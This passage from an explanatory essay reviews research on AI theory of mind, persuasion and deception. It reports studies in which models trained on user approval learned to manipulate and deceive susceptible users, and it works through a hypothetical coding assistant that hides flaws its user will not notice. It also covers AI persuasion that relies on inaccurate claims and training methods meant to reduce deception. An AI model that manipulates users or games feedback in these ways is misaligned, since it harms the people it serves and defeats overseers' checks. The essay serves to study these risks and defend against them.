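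Moore and colleagues suggest that o3 succeeded by flooding the conversation with information, but their own check does not directly support this. After they controlled for the persuader and the game's condition, the number of facts revealed did not predict success, and in the role-playing experiment longer messages were associated with less success. However, they counted only the game's nine facts, so the count leaves out additions like the kelp.

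### Producing beliefs by moving people and objects

*Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues, 2026) tests persuasion without conversation, so the model cannot use rhetoric at all. The model acts inside a Sally-Anne story, where it has to make characters hold a particular belief. It can send characters in and out of rooms, move objects, put them in containers and change their state. The characters do what they are told and believe only what they have seen.

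One goal might be for Olivia to believe the laptop is in the break room when she is in the cafeteria and the laptop is at reception. The model can achieve this in three steps: take Olivia and the laptop to the break room, send Olivia to the cafeteria, and move the laptop to reception while she can't see it. If the model moves the laptop before Olivia leaves, she sees it go and the plan fails. Harder goals involve beliefs about other people's beliefs, or combine up to three such goals.

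Slater and colleagues tested six models on 600 tasks, built from 120 goals in five settings, including a hospital and a wedding reception. Forty people did 15 tasks each, using a drag-and-drop display instead of text. The researchers also gave the models matching stories in which the goal had already come about, and asked what each character believed. To pass a story, a model had to answer every question about it correctly. The percentages below are calculated from the study's statistical tables.

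| | Producing true beliefs | Producing false beliefs | Answering questions about the false beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 86% | 0% | 7% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 88% | under 1% | 10% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69% | 34% | 84% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 77% | 36% | 81% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 64% | 48% | 81% |
| People | 89% | 55% | – |
| GPT-5 | 88% | 80% | 77% |

GPT-5 completed about 80% of the tasks overall and was the only model to do better than people. Models in the middle of the table showed the familiar gap between literal and functional theory of mind. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, could usually say what a character wrongly believed but could produce the same belief only a third of the time. GPT-5 had no such gap, but it often failed the questions for goals it had achieved (74 of 440) or answered them correctly for goals it had missed (62), so its two abilities seem only loosely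 connected.

This is better evidence of planning than a persuasion score, because a model can't succeed through eloquence. It is weaker evidence of understanding belief. Every character believes what he or she last saw, so a model that knows this rule and can plan ahead will succeed. The model also never has to find out what anybody believes or wants, which is what o3 failed to do. The human scores are only a rough baseline, because Slater and colleagues admitted only people who had passed two practice tasks, and each task had just one human attempt.

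### Is it reassuring that false beliefs are harder to produce?

All six models, like the people, produced true beliefs more often than false ones. Slater and colleagues call this "a positive signal for alignment efforts", because it could mean that models are better at honest tasks than at deceptive ones.

The table suggests that the two Haiku models were far better at producing true beliefs than false ones because they lack a skill, not because they are more honest than GPT-5. To produce a true belief, a model can usually just bring about the state of affairs while the character is in the room. To produce a false one, it has to keep track of the difference between what is true and what the character has seen. The Haiku models could do the first very well but could almost never do the second.

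The gap also shrinks as models improve. It was more than 85 percentage points for the Haiku models, between 16 and 41 for the three in the middle, and 8 for GPT-5, the best model tested. People's gap was 34 points, so GPT-5 had less trouble with false beliefs, relative to true ones, than people did. Every model in the study was following instructions, and Slater and colleagues note that their results don't show when a model would choose to pursue a false belief.

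True beliefs can be harmful. In MindGames, the persuader wins by producing two true beliefs and withholding the facts that would have led the target to a different choice, so a model that could produce only true beliefs could still play the game perfectly.

### How much persuasion depends on knowing the listener

Outside these games, studies of political persuasion give some idea of how much more persuasive an AI system becomes by adapting to the individual. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 language models talk to 76,977 people in Britain about 707 political issues. The researchers measured how far people's agreement moved on a 0 to 100 scale, compared with people who had no such conversation.

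To test personalisation, the researchers gave some models the person's initial opinion and their explanation of it. They trained others on conversations labelled with people's age, gender, politics and other details, or used such details to pick the most promising of several replies. Personalisation added 0.43 points on average to a persuasive effect of about 9 points, and no version added more than 1 point.

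Providing information worked better. A prompt to supply facts and evidence moved people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a prompt that only asked the model to be as persuasive as it could. Two strategies that depend on the listener did worse than this second prompt: moral reframing, which presents the case in terms of the listener's own values, and deep canvassing, in which the persuader asks about the listener's experiences and listens. Across all conditions, the number of checkable claims explained 44% of the variation in persuasiveness.

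The models without personal details could still read what each person wrote and respond to it, so the comparison measures only what advance information adds and does not quite show that modelling the listener is useless. A conversation was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model. Some of that advantage may come from answering the person's objections, and some from saying more. Researchers could separate the two by giving some people replies that the model had written to somebody else with the same opinion.

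That might also help explain why studies of personalisation disagree. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) contrasts the result with Matz and colleagues' (2024) finding that AI-written messages tailored to a person's psychological profile were significantly more persuasive than untailored ones. Someone writing a single message can adapt it only to what they already know, whereas a conversation partner can adapt along the way.

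### Many arguments instead of the right one

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with skilled human persuaders. The AI systems moved opinions by 4.6 points more than elite competitive debaters, who had chosen the issues and researched them for about eight hours. The AI systems also moved opinions by 5.9 points more than professional canvassers. In a separate experiment, people could donate part of a £1 bonus to a charity. Talking to the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for talking to a canvasser.

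The AI's advantage seems to come from speed and volume. It wrote about 294 words per message almost instantly, while debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to human speed and length, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and it was equally as persuasive as debaters who had practised against it. If the AI had a much better model of its listeners, it would probably have kept some advantage. Attending to the listener did not help human persuaders either. Their conversations that relied on stories, the other person's values or open questions were no more persuasive than those that relied on facts.

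Hackenburg and colleagues can't say why more claims persuade more. They suggest, as one possibility, that a listener who hears many arguments is more likely to hear one that matters to her. A persuader could then use many claims as a substitute for theory of mind. If each claim has a 5% chance of changing her mind, the chance that at least one does is 46% with 12 claims and 85% with 37. A persuader who knew what she cared about would need only one claim. Using many claims doesn't work in MindGames when the target is the program, because the extra facts make the target choose something else. This is partly why that version is hard for o3.

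Claims don't have to be true to persuade people. In the 2025 study, the settings that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. When one version of GPT-4o was told to use information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% otherwise. But when Hackenburg and colleagues told a model to fabricate, it was no more persuasive, so the errors were probably a by-product of making more claims. In the 2026 study, accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive, and listeners could hardly tell which persuaders had made things up. The trade-off may not be permanent, since the newer chatbot in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) made almost three times as many claims per message as the 2025 models, and 95.7% of its claims passed the accuracy threshold.

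The participants in these studies were paid, and their conversations typically lasted 9 to 14 minutes. The effects faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

### Learning whom to manipulate

An average can hide a large effect on a few people. If personal details made a model 20 points more persuasive for 2% of listeners and made no difference for the rest, the average gain would be 0.4 points, about what Hackenburg and colleagues found. Their results don't show that this happened, but another experiment suggests how it could happen.

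In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained language models to win approval from simulated users, as a company might train a chatbot on thumbs-up ratings. Some of the users rated harmful replies highly, such as replies that encouraged a habit they were trying to give up. The models reliably learned to manipulate or deceive users for approval. When only 2% of the users were susceptible, the models learned to recognise and manipulate them while treating everyone else properly.

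Nobody had told the models to manipulate anyone. Lang and colleagues had shown in theory that ratings can reward an assistant for hiding its errors, and here the ratings rewarded the models for choosing which users to manipulate. Further safety training, or using a second model to filter out bad replies during training, helped in some settings. In others these measures backfired, and sometimes the manipulation became subtler.

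The models may have done this without working out what the users believed. They needed only to link certain signs in a message to the kind of reply that had earned approval, the associative ability that Moore and colleagues attribute to o3. The simulated users may also have given clearer signs of susceptibility than real users do. But companies do collect data on user approval, and a model trained on it gets millions of chances to learn which signs matter.

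Ordinary checks would easily miss such behaviour. An auditor who reads 100 random conversations will come across two susceptible users on average, and has a 13% chance of coming across none. A better check, adapted from the true-belief control, would send the model pairs of messages that make the same request and differ only in a sign of susceptibility, then compare the replies.

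## Judging whether better theory of mind makes a system safer

Better theory of mind could help a chatbot pick out susceptible users or help an assistant notice its user's misunderstandings, since both involve inferring someone's state of mind from a few messages. Some researchers expect it to make AI safer because a system has to understand people to serve them well, while others expect it to make AI more dangerous because deceiving people also requires understanding them. Another, hopeful view is that the ability will help the targets of manipulation more than the manipulators.

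### Inferring what people want

Better theory of mind could make a system safer because people can't state everything they want. A system that models their minds can infer much of what they leave out, so it should serve them better than one that relies only on their words. Khamassi, Nahon and Chatila (2024) argue that what they call strong alignment requires reasoning about people's intentions, because a system that can't do this may not recognise that a situation puts human values at risk.

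*LLM Theory of Mind and Alignment* (Street, 2024) gives the example of a user who writes "Help me file my tax return". She may want to find an adviser, fill in the form or learn how filing works, and a good answer depends on which of these she means. But a system can also infer the wrong goal. In another example, a user complains about her boss and the assistant infers that she wants to resign, when she only wants clarification about a new project.

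A system may correctly infer one of a person's wishes and still satisfy the wrong one. For example, someone may want to vote for the candidate who would do most for her community, yet prefer answers that never challenge her political views. A system that predicts her feelings well can please her with such answers and leave her worse informed. Street adds that mental states are short-lived, so a system that aligns with them can soon be misaligned again.

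The main objection is that a system can know what people want without pursuing it, as a confidence trickster does. An assistance game avoids this problem by assuming that the machine's objective is to help, but a developer has to produce that objective by training. Supporters of the argument reply that once a model can judge what people would want, developers can use its judgements to reward a system for doing it.

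Matthew Barnett's *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023) started a long exchange about how much this reply is worth. He addressed researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), who had warned for years that alignment would be very hard. As Barnett read them, they had thought it would be hard to specify a function that takes an outcome and returns roughly the value that ordinary people would give it. He thought that asking GPT-4 to judge outcomes already came close to having such a function. He did not claim that the MIRI researchers had expected AI to misunderstand human values.

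Critics replied that GPT-4's judgements are only a proxy, because its training rewarded answers that people approved of. A more capable system that optimised for those judgements might find outcomes that score well but that people would hate. Some participants also thought the two sides meant different things by "human values". Barnett's evidence concerns the values people express when asked, while MIRI was more interested in what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer.

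Barnett seems right that developers no longer have to write down every ordinary human wish. But we can infer little from this about what a trained system will pursue, and a better model of people can even make the result worse. Suppose an assistant that writes code is trained on a user's ratings. Each flaw in the code does her 1 unit of harm, whether or not she notices it. She notices half the flaws and takes 1 point off her rating for each of these. Fixing a flaw carries a penalty of 0.2 points for effort. If the assistant can't tell which flaws she will notice, it loses 0.5 points on average by leaving one in, so it fixes them all. If it can tell, it fixes only the flaws she will notice and leaves the other half in the code. If training penalised every flaw, the assistant would fix them all in both cases.

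The argument therefore also has to assume that training rewards what people want rather than what they think they are getting. Developers can check this by comparing how many flaws remain that reviewers would usually notice with how many remain that they would usually miss.

Some evidence from inside a model suggests that agreeing with a user's mistake resembles lying. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) compares the 100 internal features of Llama-3.1-8B most closely linked to sycophantic agreement with the 100 most closely linked to lying, and finds 41 in common. However, sycophantic agreement also shares 24 with judging whether film reviews are positive, so part of the overlap probably comes from evaluating statements in general.

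### Understanding people without caring about them

Psychologists distinguish cognitive empathy, understanding how someone feels, from affective empathy, feeling it with them. A person can lose one and keep the other. Street cites a 2009 study by Shamay-Tsoory and colleagues, who found that damage to one part of the frontal lobe impaired affective empathy and damage to another impaired cognitive empathy.

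Research on psychopathy also shows that a person can understand others well and care little about them. James Blair and colleagues reported in 1996 that psychopathic prisoners did as well as other prisoners on an advanced theory-of-mind test. In 2013 Decety and colleagues scanned the brains of 121 imprisoned men as they looked at pictures of injuries and imagined them happening to themselves or to somebody else. The men who scored high on psychopathy responded normally when they imagined their own pain, but not when they imagined another person's. *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap* (Carauleanu, Vaiana and colleagues, 2024) combines such results with findings that people with psychopathic traits are more likely to deceive and manipulate. These are correlations, so they don't show that the unusual brain response causes the deceit.

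Caring about others may still normally come with understanding them. On one theory, the brain learns to predict reward and harm from its own detailed model of the world. Once it has learned that a burnt hand is bad, the thought of someone else's burnt hand may be similar enough to trigger the same prediction, producing empathy.

*Against empathy-by-default* disputes this. Critics of the theory argue that a competent learner will soon learn that a friend eating a biscuit is not the same as eating it oneself, and will stop expecting a reward. Defenders answer that evolution may have given the brain some mechanism that prevents this correction. If so, a machine would need an equivalent, and we should not expect one to appear by itself. A more accurate theory of mind could even weaken accidental empathy if the critics are right, because the system would get better at telling others apart from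 itself.

### What children do with a better theory of mind

The argument that theory of mind increases the risk of deception is also simple. To deceive someone deliberately, a system has to predict what they will believe, and a better model of their mind improves the prediction. According to the review *The Role of Cognition in Dishonest Behavior*, a liar first has to work out what the other person already knows and expects to hear. The argument applies mainly to deception that has to be tailored to a particular person, because a model can also persuade people by making a large number of claims, with little planning theory of mind.

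Ding and colleagues tested whether training in theory of mind leads children to lie in *Theory-of-Mind Training Causes Honest Young Children to Lie* (2015). A child hid a sweet under one of two cups, and the experimenter asked where it was and then chose the cup the child pointed to. The child could keep the sweet only by lying. The researchers selected 42 children aged about three who had told the truth in all ten rounds, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Understanding Others’ Thoughts Enables Young Kids to Lie*. Some then had six sessions of theory-of-mind training, including an unexpected-contents task, while the others practised reasoning about quantities.

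Afterwards, the trained children lied in about six rounds out of ten and the others in fewer than two, according to South Carolina Public Radio's *Is Your 4-Year-Old A Liar?* (2015). The difference lasted for more than a month. The children presumably wanted the sweets from the start, so the training seems to have given them the ability to lie, not the motive. But lying was the only way to win this game, so the result is little evidence of how honest the children were outside it.

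Similar training can also lead children to tell lies meant to be kind. In *Advanced theory of mind and children’s prosocial lie-telling in middle childhood*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 66 children aged nine and ten to four weekly lessons on stories about either mental states or physical events. Before the lessons, none of the children had told a polite lie about a disappointing present. Two weeks after the lessons ended, those who had discussed mental states were more likely to tell such a lie. The effect was gone after six months.

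Outside such experiments, theory of mind is only weakly related to how children behave. *Theory of mind and prosocial behavior in childhood* (Imuta, Henry and colleagues, 2016) combined 76 studies of 6,432 children aged 2 to 12. Children with better theory of mind helped, cooperated and comforted more, but the correlation was 0.19, so theory of mind accounts for under 4% of the variation. Gao and colleagues cite two meta-analyses that also found small associations with lying. In one of them, the association was about as strong for selfish lies as for kind ones.

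Results on dishonesty vary by study and by which part of theory of mind is measured. Zhao, Shang and colleagues (2021), in *A Longitudinal Study of the Relations Between Theory of Mind, Executive Function*, tested 97 children three times, about four months apart. Understanding what others want and know predicted the development of lying, but understanding false beliefs did not. *Interpretive Diversity Understanding, Parental Practices, and Contextual Factors* mentions a study in which preschoolers with better theory of mind cheated less in a guessing game. But Street cites research in which the ringleaders among school bullies had better theory of mind than their followers, their victims and the victims' defenders.

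The training studies suggest that understanding others adds to what a child can do, and that the situation then affects which kind of lie she tells. None of this evidence supports the idea that such understanding makes a child good or bad in general. A machine's developers create much of its situation through the rewards they use in training. The small correlations in children are less reassuring about machines, because children usually have some sympathy for others and adults who correct them.

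### Whether the ability favours defence

Some advocates of research on machine theory of mind suggest that better theory of mind should protect agents from exploitation more than it helps others exploit them. They argue that recognising hostile intent is easier than manipulating someone, because an agent only has to spot a pattern to recognise it, while a manipulator has to keep up a deception and adapt it to the target's responses. They present this as a hypothesis that still needs testing.

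Even if defenders have the easier task, as the argument assumes, they may not gain more from an improvement. If recognising attacks is so easy that defenders already do it well, further progress will mostly help attackers. A defender also has to avoid suspecting honest people, which proved difficult for the anomaly detector in the ultimatum game. And recognising an attack is useless unless the agent acts on it, and language models often fail to act on what they know about others.

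Attackers may also be able to try again. Suppose a defender recognises 95% of attempts. If it can permanently exclude an attacker after recognising one attempt, the attacker succeeds only if the first attempt goes unnoticed, which happens 5% of the time. If the attacker can return under a new name and make 50 independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is 92%. To keep that chance below 10%, the defender would have to recognise about 99.8% of attempts. In this example, reliably identifying returning attackers helps the defence more than a considerable improvement in theory of mind.

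A design like that of Ding and colleagues could test whether theory of mind helps defenders more than attackers. Researchers would train one copy of a model on tasks about beliefs and intentions, and another on equally demanding tasks that involve no minds. Each copy would then play both attacker and defender in negotiations where one side may be trying to cheat. If theory of mind helps defenders more, they should lose less when both sides have had the theory-of-mind training than when neither has.

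The test should include honest partners, so that a defender can't score well by refusing every deal. Attackers should be able to practise against the defence. The test should also include human targets, with and without an assistant that warns them. Better language models don't improve their users' theory of mind, so people benefit only if a system with that ability is working for them.

### Strengthening the ability or restricting it

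Street's analysis suggests deciding separately for each use how accurate a system's theory of mind should be, because the same inference can help in one use and do harm in another. A developer could instead respond to the first argument by making the system's theory of mind as accurate as possible for every use.

| Use | What better theory of mind could add | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Carrying out vague requests | The system picks the meaning the user had in mind | It helps with a harmful wish that it has understood correctly |
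| Explaining and teaching | Explanations fit what the learner already knows | Some users get worse answers, or the system leaves out facts to mislead them |
| Emotional support | Responses suit the user's feelings | The user reveals too much or comes to depend on the system |
| Settling disagreements in a group | The system sees how each person will take a proposal | It gains too much influence, based on guesses that nobody has confirmed |
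| Negotiating for a user | The user gets better terms | People without such an assistant lose out |

Street cites evidence that language models already give less accurate answers to users who seem less able to judge the answers.

The opposite approach is to restrict what a system models about its users. *A Survey of Theory of Mind in Large Language Models* (Nguyen, 2025) reports that language models can infer a writer's age, gender, education and social status, even from anonymised text. Chen and colleagues used probes to read such characteristics from a model's internal activity, with 80% average accuracy on real conversations. The model's inferences became more accurate as conversations went on.

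Withholding personal data from a model would protect privacy, but it might not make the model much less persuasive, since personalisation added little on average in political experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues. The model could also still infer much of the withheld data from the conversation.

Nguyen mentions stronger measures, such as training a model to unlearn something or editing its internal activity, but only as research directions. Removing a model's ability to represent users' beliefs would also remove the help that depends on it. For example, a helper that can't represent the colleague's mistaken belief about where the tea is can't warn her that somebody has swapped the shelves.

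A narrower limit seems more promising. An assistant for tax returns needs to know what its user understands about tax, but not whether she is lonely. This limit is hard to enforce inside the network, because the model may still get the same information in another way after a developer removes one readable signal. Developers can at least make the inferences visible. Chen and colleagues designed a dashboard that shows users what the model has inferred about them and lets them change it.

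### Training a model to treat others like itself

A third possibility is to leave the ability alone and change how the system uses it. *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (2025) trains models over whole conversations to deceive less. One of its measures is belief misalignment, the gap between what the listener believes and the truth. It can detect the selective truths that win MindGames, which a check for false statements would miss. But it requires knowing what the listener believes, which developers rarely know about real users.

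Carauleanu and colleagues instead change how a model processes situations involving another person. In their adaptation of Hagendorff's burglary scenario, the model can deceive a rival burglar called Bob by sending him to the room with the cheap item.

For training, the researchers wrote pairs of prompts that differ only in whom they concern. In one, the model wants to steal the item and has to suggest a room to itself. In the other, Bob wants to steal it and the model has to suggest a room to him. They then adjusted the model to reduce the difference between its internal activity on the two prompts:

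Loss = mean of (A_self − A_other)²

A_self and A_other are the activations at one chosen layer. Carauleanu and colleagues call the similarity between these activations self-other overlap. They repeated the training five times for each model and tested each trained version on 250 new versions of the scenario. The table also shows results from two further tests after training. In the treasure hunt, the model again competes with Bob for something valuable. In the belief test, it has to say where Bob thinks an object is when Bob and the model have seen it in different places.

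| Model | Deceptive answers before | Deceptive answers after | Deceptive answers in the treasure hunt | Correct on Bob's belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 73.6% | 17.3% | 99.7% | 100% |
| Gemma-2-27B | 100% | 9.4% | 0% | 100% |
| CalmeRys-78B | 100% | 2.7% | 0% | 95.2% |

Asking the models to be honest had almost no effect. Scores on a general test of conversation fell by less than half a point out of ten. An earlier version of *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap* gives Mistral's deception rate as 95.2% before training and 15.9% after, so the starting rate probably depends a good deal on the details of the test.

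The belief test suggests that the models could still represent Bob's beliefs and had changed only how they acted. However, a model asked to suggest a room to itself will naturally name the one with the expensive item. The training may therefore have taught the models to name that room whoever asks, and in this scenario that answer counts as honest. A control could have Bob ask where the cheap item is, so that an honest model would name the other room.

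Critics also object that a helper shouldn't treat people's wishes as its own. If a person wants coffee, the helper should bring her some, not get some for itself. Carauleanu and colleagues reply that the method can preserve useful distinctions between self and other, and that developers can add a term to the loss that penalises changes in ordinary behaviour.

They used such a term in a second experiment, in which one simulated agent could lure another into a trap. They measured overlap by comparing the first agent's internal activity when the other agent was in view and when it was not, treating a small difference as high overlap. Over 500 or more episodes, this measure always distinguished agents trained to deceive from honest ones. After overlap training, a deceptive agent behaved much more like an honest one.

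But the honest agent just went to its goal and had no reason to pay attention to the other agent. Its activity would have differed little between the two cases even if it had been indifferent to the other agent. High overlap can therefore mean that an agent ignores its partner, which would be a serious defect in a helper.

It is also unclear whether the effect would last in a more capable system. Such a system would easily distinguish itself from Bob, and critics think it might undo the training once it reflected on its goals. Supporters argue that because the method doesn't reward a model for appearing honest, it gives the model less reason to learn to hide deception. Carauleanu and colleagues acknowledge that they used only simple scenarios, and plan to test models that have to conceal their intentions over long periods.

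### The European ban on harmful manipulation

The law can also limit what developers do with the ability. Since February 2025, Article 5 of the EU AI Act has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban applies only when the technique is meant to materially distort people's behaviour, or has that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The technique must also lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and cause or be reasonably likely to cause significant harm. The article also bans systems that cause such harm by exploiting people's age, disability, or social or economic situation. Companies that break these rules risk fines of up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

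The ban covers what a system does to people, not how well it understands them. An assistant may infer that its user knows little about pensions and explain them more simply. If it uses the same inference to hide the charges and sell her a ruinous plan, its provider may be breaking the law. The effect is enough to break the ban, so a company whose chatbot had learned from user ratings to encourage some people's addictions could not defend itself merely by showing that it never intended this.

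The requirement of significant harm leaves out a lot of milder manipulation, such as a chatbot that flatters its users to keep them talking. Even in serious cases, a regulator has to show that the technique impaired someone's decision and led them to a choice they would not otherwise have made, which a single conversation will rarely prove. The regulator could use paired test messages to check whether a system treats susceptible users differently, but would still need evidence of how the system's answers affect real people.
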